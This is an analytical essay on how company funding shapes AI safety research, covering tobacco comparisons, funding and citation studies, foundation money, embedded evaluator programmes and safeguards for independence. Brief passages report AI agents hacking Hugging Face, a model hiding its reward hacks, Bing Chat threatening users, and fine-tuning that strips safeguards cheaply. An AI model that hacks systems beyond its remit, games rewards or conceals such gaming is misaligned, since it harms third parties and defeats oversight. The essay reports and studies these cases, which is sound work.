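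The Abdallas list four things that tobacco companies gained by funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over universities' decisions and events, influence over individual scientists' research questions, and a way to find sympathetic academics. Much of the research they funded was good. When the industry's research council couldn't blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds, it paid for basic cancer research that left tobacco out. The equivalent in AI safety would be a company that pays for sound research on alignment partly because the results won't threaten its business.

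The Abdallas don't claim that technology companies plan any of this, since critics have no court documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits. The Abdallas do cite leaked guidance in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their research, but the guidance wasn't addressed to academics with Google grants.

### Professors with company money

The Abdallas examined how widespread company funding is among 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. They also recorded whether a company had paid for any of a professor's graduate or postdoctoral training, or had ever employed them, even as an intern.

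| | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as a share of known cases | Yes, as a share of all 267 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant or award | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Any financial tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |

The shares calculated from known cases are probably too high. One award listed on a web page is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a CV that looks complete, so professors without company money are more likely to be classed as unknown. The true share with a company grant could be from 29%, if none of the unknown cases had one, to 73%, if all of them did.

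Later critics have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces the Abdallas' chart with a caption saying that the "large majority" of academic computer scientists have had company funding or jobs. The Abdallas warn that the four elite universities they studied don't represent the rest.

Companies apparently funded professors who wrote about the ethics of AI at the same rate as other AI professors. Of the 33 professors who had published at least one paper on the subject and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received company grants. Among all AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received them. The high rate among those who wrote about ethics is therefore not evidence that companies were courting their likeliest critics.

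The count shows that company money is common in leading departments, but it can't show that the money changed anyone's research. The Abdallas recorded only whether professors worked on AI or its ethics, not whether their topics changed after a grant, and they counted a small award early in a career the same as a large current grant. Researchers could test whether funding changed professors' topics by comparing their work before and after a first company grant with that of similar colleagues who never had one. The Abdallas offer their data on request, so researchers would only need to add the grant dates and publications.

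Casper and colleagues, who work at MIT and the Canadian institute Mila, are more concerned with how a biased choice of questions affects regulation. They argue that lawmakers who wait for strong evidence will neglect the risks that researchers have little reason or opportunity to study. If they are right, a company can avoid regulation because nobody has studied the risks of its products. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. They also note that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had company ties that the article didn't disclose.

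### Do company-funded papers get more attention?

A company could also influence a field if researchers pay more attention to the papers it funds. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences, up to 2022. It identified sponsors mainly from the acknowledgements. These are a better guide to sponsorship than authors' employers, but they omit support that authors forgot to mention. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

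Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. This doesn't show that company money makes papers influential. Companies may choose groups that were already doing well, and some company-funded papers introduce software that thousands of people then cite.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding. This comparison is misleading because it sets the threshold for high impact at each group's own h-index, the largest number n such that n papers have at least n citations each. The h-index was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers (12%) and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding (4%). A company-funded paper therefore needed only 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding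 needed 893. The medians are a fairer comparison.

In the paper's data, the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers was two percentage points above the average for all types of funding (12% if the average were 10%, for example). Papers with public funding, and papers with no funding, had a stronger tendency to cite their own kind. The abstract greatly overstates the effect for company-funded research by describing it as insular and as citing "predominantly" other company-funded papers.

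Company-funded papers also drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two groups. These findings do not show that company research cites only other company research.

The data cover all of AI and end around the time ChatGPT came out, so they are weak evidence about safety research today. But they make it plausible that a sponsor whose papers are widely read could affect what newcomers study without funding them, because newcomers often get their ideas from well-known papers. OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization seems to have had this effect, since researchers in China took up the question without OpenAI's money.

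### What companies study and what they leave out

Strauss and colleagues looked directly at the topics of generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each one among its authors' institutions.

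Companies concentrated their safety research on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did nearly all the work on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, so the companies' choice of topics may matter more than their number of papers suggests.

The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in actual use, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". They report that only 4% of company papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6% of university papers. These are shares of all generative AI papers, whether or not they concern safety. Broken down by topic, the difference looks less like a general avoidance of harm:

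| Topic | University papers | Share of university total | Company papers | Share of company total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
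| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Without medicine and misinformation, the share would be about 3% for both companies and universities. Universities run hospitals and employ people who study the media, which may explain much of their lead on those two topics. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy, perhaps because customers complain about made-up answers. The shares for persuasion and addiction, where a company might have most to hide, were about equal and very low. No paper in either group covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

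The keyword search is crude, since a paper on how teenagers use chatbots might contain none of the chosen words. The count also leaves out companies' unpublished research. Companies may know a great deal about how their products affect people, which would make the lack of published research more worrying.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. These explanations are hard to separate because both would lead to much the same research. Someone who believes that AI could cause human extinction will probably study deception in advanced models before errors in medical chatbots, whoever funds the work.

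A third explanation is cost and training, which could also explain the low figures in universities. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of people less than other researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. A computer scientist may neglect emotional dependence on chatbots because neither she nor her colleagues have ever run an experiment on people.

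The bigger limitation for studying sponsorship is that the study compares employers, so a Stanford paper counts as academic even if Google paid for it. Combining the two studies could answer the question, because one has labels for funding and the other for topics. If company-funded university papers rarely dealt with harms in use, while other papers from the same departments often did, company money would be a strong candidate explanation. Researchers would then need to find out whether the companies had changed anyone's topic or just picked people who already had suitable ones (industrial selection).

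### What four lists include

A more direct way to look for capture is to compare the research companies request with the research others request. Anthropic's 2025 list and the topics in OpenAI's 2023 call for Superalignment grants come from companies, while Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda comes from a foundation. Strauss and colleagues, none of whom works for an AI developer, define the categories of safety research and name the gaps they want filled, though they didn't set out to write a problem list.

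| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI's 2023 call | Schmidt Sciences | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what happens inside models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honesty and deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervising systems that outperform people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effects on users, such as manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
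| What developers don't tell evaluators | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and copyright | No | No | No | Yes |
| Company governance and regulation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Concentration of power | No | No | No | Only within AI research |
| Slowing development | No | No | No | No |

Every company topic in the table also appears on the foundation's agenda, so the companies are not alone in recognising these problems. But they leave out some of the foundation's topics. Schmidt Sciences asks how extended conversations with real users shape a model's behaviour, and when models start manipulating people or seeking their approval. It also wants ways to preserve human agency, measured, for example, by how much better a person does when working with an AI system. Companies could use such findings, but the findings could also support lawsuits and regulation.

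The lower rows are harder to interpret. None of the four lists includes the question of how governments or companies could slow AI development, or what would happen if they did. The foundation also leaves out company governance, probably because its agenda is explicitly technical. A critic could reply that Eric Schmidt, one of the foundation's founders, used to run Google, so the agenda isn't entirely independent of the industry.

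Researchers do write about these subjects, but in documents that someone comparing only technical lists would miss. For example, Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for regulators who want more evidence about AI risks.

A company may also have legitimate reasons to leave a topic off its list. Anthropic thinks that tests of whether models can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons should be run in secure laboratories, in coordination with governments, so it wouldn't ask a university group to run them. It also says that its list isn't comprehensive.

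How a company frames a research question may matter more than whether it lists the question at all. Because Anthropic chose questions whose answers "AI developers will find useful", most of them are written from a developer's point of view. Under the heading of AI control, Anthropic asks whether developers can ensure safety "by deploying models alongside sufficient safeguards". Someone outside the industry might first ask when a developer should not deploy a model.

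The same experiment can inform both how to improve a safety tool and whether to release a model. Suppose a monitor checks the code a model writes for deliberate flaws, and a test shows that it misses 30% of them. A developer will want a better monitor, while a regulator might want to delay the model's release. But a student who got the problem from a developer's list will probably spend the next year improving the monitor, and perhaps nobody will work out how low the miss rate has to be before release is acceptable.

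The lists can't show whether companies would refuse to fund the missing topics or simply didn't think of them, but the companies' records of rejected proposals could. If a company funded far fewer proposals on its own governance or on harms to users than equally rated proposals on other topics, it would be hard to explain the difference by saying the company hadn't thought of those topics.

### Where the foundations' money comes from

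Researchers who want to study what companies won't pay for usually turn to foundations. The most important is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and building up the field, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would be more than 130 times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. If the field's questions follow any one funder, that funder is more likely to be this foundation than a company.

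Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI safety, $160 million to Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution, shows how concentrated this funding can be. Resolution says in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. Coefficient is its only funder for now, though it hopes to raise money from several sources later. Resolution will also pass some of the money on to other alignment researchers, who may therefore depend on Coefficient without ever applying to it.

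Coefficient got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. This money is not fully independent of the AI industry, since Facebook's parent, Meta, develops AI models. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But if that non-profit funds safety research, the budget for studying Anthropic may still depend on Anthropic's share price.

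Other donors are becoming more important. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from people other than her and Moskovitz. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives the total as over $1 billion, so other donors supplied roughly a fifth.

Many of the next donors will probably be people who got rich from AI. In a September 2026 interview, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that they could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He relied on a forecast that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving away $37 billion. The estimate covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare,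 and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient.

Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at that price, AsiaOne reports. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has reached anyone yet.

Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will wholly own the fund, which suggests it will also have the final say over grants. Anthropic says much of its safety research will stay inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as help for people whose jobs AI affects, so the fund may have little direct effect on academic safety research.

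OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. It can restrain the company, but doing so might reduce the value of the foundation's main asset.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This overstates the situation in 2026, when Facebook money still pays for most of that scrutiny, but it is a reasonable warning about the next few years. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and spends a tenth of its assets each year. If a new law halved the value of the shares, the foundation's annual budget would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Its staff might still fund the research behind such a law, but their own budget would shrink if that research helped the law pass.

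A foundation can remove this conflict by selling its shares and buying others. Personal ties would remain, and donors may dislike funding attacks on a company where their friends work. But people who have worked at an AI company may be more worried about its products than the public is, and some will want to fund such scrutiny. Berger said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", and told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

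To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers could compare donors who still hold AI shares with donors who have similar views about AI but no shares. If the shareholders gave as much as the others to research on regulation, company conduct and slowing development, the source of their wealth would matter much less. This comparison would require foundations to reveal which donors paid for which grants, but many donors prefer to stay anonymous.

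### The case for the companies

One argument in the companies' defense is that developers often see problems first. Google discovered from its own training records that a model was mentioning fewer of its reward hacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over several days. Outsiders can't propose research on failures they have never heard of, so a list that developers write may be the quickest way for academics to learn about them. Safety also makes up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% at the universities that Strauss and colleagues studied, which would be odd if companies wanted to avoid the subject.

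It also seems unfair to expect a technical list to cover everything. Kirby's lists left out most of mathematics, and nobody took that as an attempt to suppress it. Anthropic's alignment researchers know how models behave, but their views on competition law would probably be less useful than an economist's. A company would also face much fiercer criticism for writing the research agenda for its own regulation than for leaving the subject to others.

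Other funders pay for subjects that companies leave out. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation supported the study by Strauss and colleagues. Coefficient Giving has recently hired someone to lead its work on AI policy in Washington, and its staff have recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is starting programmes on the economics of AI. Companies also fund some work on social questions. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, according to Olson.

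This defence depends on how much money the other subjects get, which a few examples can't establish. Testing it would require adding up spending by topic across companies, foundations and governments, then comparing the totals with a ranking of the topics' importance by people who take money from none of these funders. If research on company conduct received a reasonable share of funding from other sources, its absence from company lists would do little harm.

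The defenders' best evidence would be sponsored research that embarrassed its sponsor. OpenAI's Superalignment grants provide a partial example. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of the safeguards from one of its models. This took ten harmful examples and cost less than 20 cents. OpenAI then gave Qi a grant, which did not stop him from studying why safeguards are so easy to remove. However, the experiments in the paper that credits the grant used models from Meta and Google, so they revealed failures in competitors' models rather than OpenAI's.

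After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse what its agents had done. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. Stan points out that a foundation had therefore paid to build the expertise the company needed. To its credit, OpenAI let outsiders examine a serious failure. But it chose the investigators, and it could hardly have kept the incident quiet when the victim was another organisation.

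Both examples concern technical flaws, which a company can fix and its customers want fixed. The critics' charge is mainly about other questions, such as whether a developer released a model too early or whether its product makes people dependent. A company could answer much of the charge by paying a university team to study its release decisions and letting the team publish even unfavourable results. If companies kept turning down good proposals of that kind while paying for more research on monitoring and fine-tuning models, the comparison with tobacco would become much harder to dismiss.

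## Which safeguards limit a sponsor's influence, and do they work?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Researchers name their sponsors so that readers can take the funding into account when judging the results. This only works if they list every sponsor. The prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy left out some of its authors' company ties. A note added later says that several authors "have unlisted affiliations", as Casper and colleagues point out, but it doesn't name the authors or the companies.

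Disclosure helps people study bias but doesn't remove it, as Lisa Bero told the National Academies workshop. Readers also can't tell from a funding statement who thought of the research question. Adding a sentence on where the question came from would take researchers little effort and give readers more information about a sponsor's influence on the agenda.

### The Health Effects Institute

Other safeguards take decisions away from the sponsor. The standard example is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers set up in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. The agency and the industry each pay about half of its core budget.

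Both sponsors can suggest topics and comment on the institute's five-year research plan. They can't choose the scientists, edit a report or stop its publication. One committee of outside scientists selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in selection, reviews the results, and the institute publishes the committee's commentary alongside them.

The best-known test of this design came in the 1990s, after two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied on them when it set stricter limits in 1997, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard, which had run one of the studies, asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The reanalysis team worked from the original data and in 2000 largely confirmed the findings. Carmakers had helped pay for a result that supported tighter regulation. This is only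 one case, and one the institute's admirers like to cite, but a body under the carmakers' control seems unlikely to have published the same report.

The institute probably owes much of its independence to having two sponsors with different interests, since each would object if the other gained control. The tobacco companies behind the Center for Indoor Air Research had no such conflict with each other. The AI Safety Fund falls between these two cases because its funders include rival companies and philanthropists but no regulator. The Alignment Project has a government body in charge.

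The Health Effects Institute studies what pollution does to people, and its rules do little about questions outside that subject, such as whether carmakers are honest about how much they emit. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University began testing diesel cars on the road, and their results led to the discovery that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. A different non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, funded that work.

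### The right to publish

A contractual right to publish stops a sponsor from suppressing a result it dislikes. Bero described 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published. Doctors who read only the published trials would have overrated the drug.

Sponsors often have a legitimate reason to see a paper before it is published, such as checking it for trade secrets. A contract can allow for that by giving the sponsor, say, 30 days to comment, after which the researchers may publish. Thinking Machines Lab's terms set no such deadline. Researchers have also told Bero that funders suggest changes to the contract after a project has started. A doctoral student halfway through a thesis would find it hard to refuse.

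The right to publish is also a weaker safeguard when the sponsor holds the data, as Meta did in the largest collaboration so far between a social media company and outside academics.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020, Meta's researchers and 17 academics began studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The academics arranged in advance to publish whatever they found without interference from the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took none of the money. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

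Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an independent observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership and sat in on about 350 online meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained his reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

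The academics controlled the studies' design and the interpretation of the results, and they could run experiments that no outsider could have run alone. In one, described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, the team removed political adverts from tens of thousands of people's feeds for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or political knowledge.

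Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It also ruled out experiments with new features, so the academics could test what happened when people left Facebook or saw posts in date order, but not whether a different design would reduce polarisation. The academics never had the raw data about individual users. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.

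They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team wanted data on who followed whom and understood that Meta had refused to provide it. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

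Meta influenced the order of the papers too. The project planned 17, and the company's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. They had good practical reasons, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in top journals. The academics agreed, so the first four papers produced headlines suggesting Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation, while a broader study of what people see on Facebook, led by an assistant professor who needed it for tenure, had to wait.

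The academics also could not control what Meta said about their work. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, presented the first papers as further evidence that its platforms do little harm on their own. Wagner and *Science* both thought his claim went beyond the findings.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to inconsistent statistical standards. In one experiment, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The result would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, but it failed after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. It would also have passed the more lenient test that Meta's staff had used in an earlier study of the platform's benefits. The correction was good practice, but readers who compare the two studies will find the benefits better established than the harms, partly because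 the test for harms was stricter.

Wagner also doubts that academics elsewhere could follow the rule against taking the company's money. The American team had university resources to pay for research assistants and even a public relations firm, but many researchers in poorer countries lack such resources.

### Access to AI companies

Rules about funding don't determine who can see inside a company. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

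Earlier trials suggest that this kind of access is useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in March, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research had less time and access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

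On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors for a pilot programme.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
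| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, no payment, OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

These terms give outsiders considerable access and freedom to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see models' unedited reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refuses. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

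The restrictions matter most for the models that the public knows least about. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users in a test, it couldn't publish the result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but regulators and other researchers might never hear of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

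Researchers objected that this was much less than Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation before the company fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly take back.

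OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet. It said it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, which should help show whether the pilot was a first step or a retreat.

Two months earlier, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Goodfire's role is the hardest to reconcile with those conditions. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, although he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that the firm is not desperate to please. Charnock and colleagues recommend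 that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company give reasons whenever it refuses a request.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. In November, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. This is some evidence that evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation can still publish findings that are inconvenient for it.

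### Legal protection for everyone else

Few academics will work inside an AI company, so most test its models as ordinary customers. The terms of service often forbid methods that safety tests require, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. The company could close the accounts of researchers who break these terms or, in principle, sue them.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at MIT, Princeton and elsewhere proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these people or suspend their accounts, and could let universities or another independent body decide who qualifies. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

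American law has changed slowly. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue, and a study of bias or emotional dependence may not count as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks because it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. The office reviews exemptions every three years, and the next decision is due in 2027. Until then, researchers depend largely on what each company promises.

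Europe has gone further with social media. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, and national regulators decide who qualifies. This would have reduced the reliance on company permission that "independence by permission" describes, but the rules weren't written for AI developers. Wagner also wants legal protection for the companies' own researchers, so they can speak more openly about what data exist. Similar protection at AI companies might help academics ask better questions.

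### Who chooses the topic

A sponsor can decide which questions its money funds even when everyone follows the rules and every published result is correct. Suppose a company pays for a call for proposals on monitoring AI agents. An independent panel picks the winners, the contract guarantees their right to publish, and every paper names the sponsor. A political scientist proposes to study whether the company released its last agent too early, but the administrator rejects the proposal as off topic before the panel sees it.

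A company that gives outside assessors access to its models can also influence what they study. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors in September. The pilot that followed concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues, who work outside the company, recommend starting with much the same subjects, so OpenAI may well have chosen sensibly. But the pilot does not focus on how OpenAI decides that a model is ready for public release.

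Open calls directly limit a sponsor's influence by letting researchers propose their own questions, but the sponsor gives up most of its power to redirect research. Kyle Myers found that scientists rarely apply to do work far from what they already do, so an open call will mostly produce more of what the field was already studying. A sponsor who wants to fill a gap has to name it. One compromise is to name topics but reserve part of the budget, perhaps a quarter, for good proposals on anything else. UK AISI accepted ideas from outside its list but didn't set money aside for them.

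A sponsor can also let other people write its list of open problems. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered medical questions, and doesn't let drug companies take part. An AI version might include teachers, nurses, judges and people who use chatbots for companionship. They would know little about training methods, but they might well ask about addiction, which didn't appear in any of the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues counted.

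A long list of authors protects against a sponsor's influence less than it appears to. The Brussels Declaration, a 2017 statement of principles for using science in policy, carried 165 names. Bero found that 26 of them had ties to the tobacco or alcohol industry, and that the text matched a plan the tobacco industry had drawn up 20 years earlier. Many of the large AI safety lists include company staff among their authors, which is reasonable given what they know, but readers can't tell from the number of institutions on the title page who proposed or cut each question.

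Public money helps when the government wants to know something that companies don't want to know, but it doesn't always help, as the gaps in UK AISI's list for economists show. Governments that hope to attract AI companies may be reluctant to annoy them. The best protection is probably several funders with conflicting interests, so that one may fund a question another avoids. This worked in the Volkswagen case, but that is only one success, and nobody has counted the questions that no one funded.

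### Reading a call or a problem list

A researcher thinking of applying can learn a lot from the published documents in an hour.

- Who wrote it? Check where the authors work and whether outsiders drafted the questions or only endorsed them. If the text says how the authors chose the topics, as Open Philanthropy's did, so much the better.
- Who selects? Look for the names of the panel, and for any rule that lets sponsors score, veto or see applications. The people who screen out "irrelevant" proposals matter as much as the panel.
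- Who may publish? Search the terms for "approval" and "consent". A right to comment within 30 days is normal, while approval with no deadline is a veto. Find out who will hold the data, and whether you can keep a copy.
- What is missing? Compare the topics with a list from someone who has different interests, such as a regulator or a consumer group. Then pick the most awkward question the sponsor left out and write to ask whether a proposal on it would be eligible.
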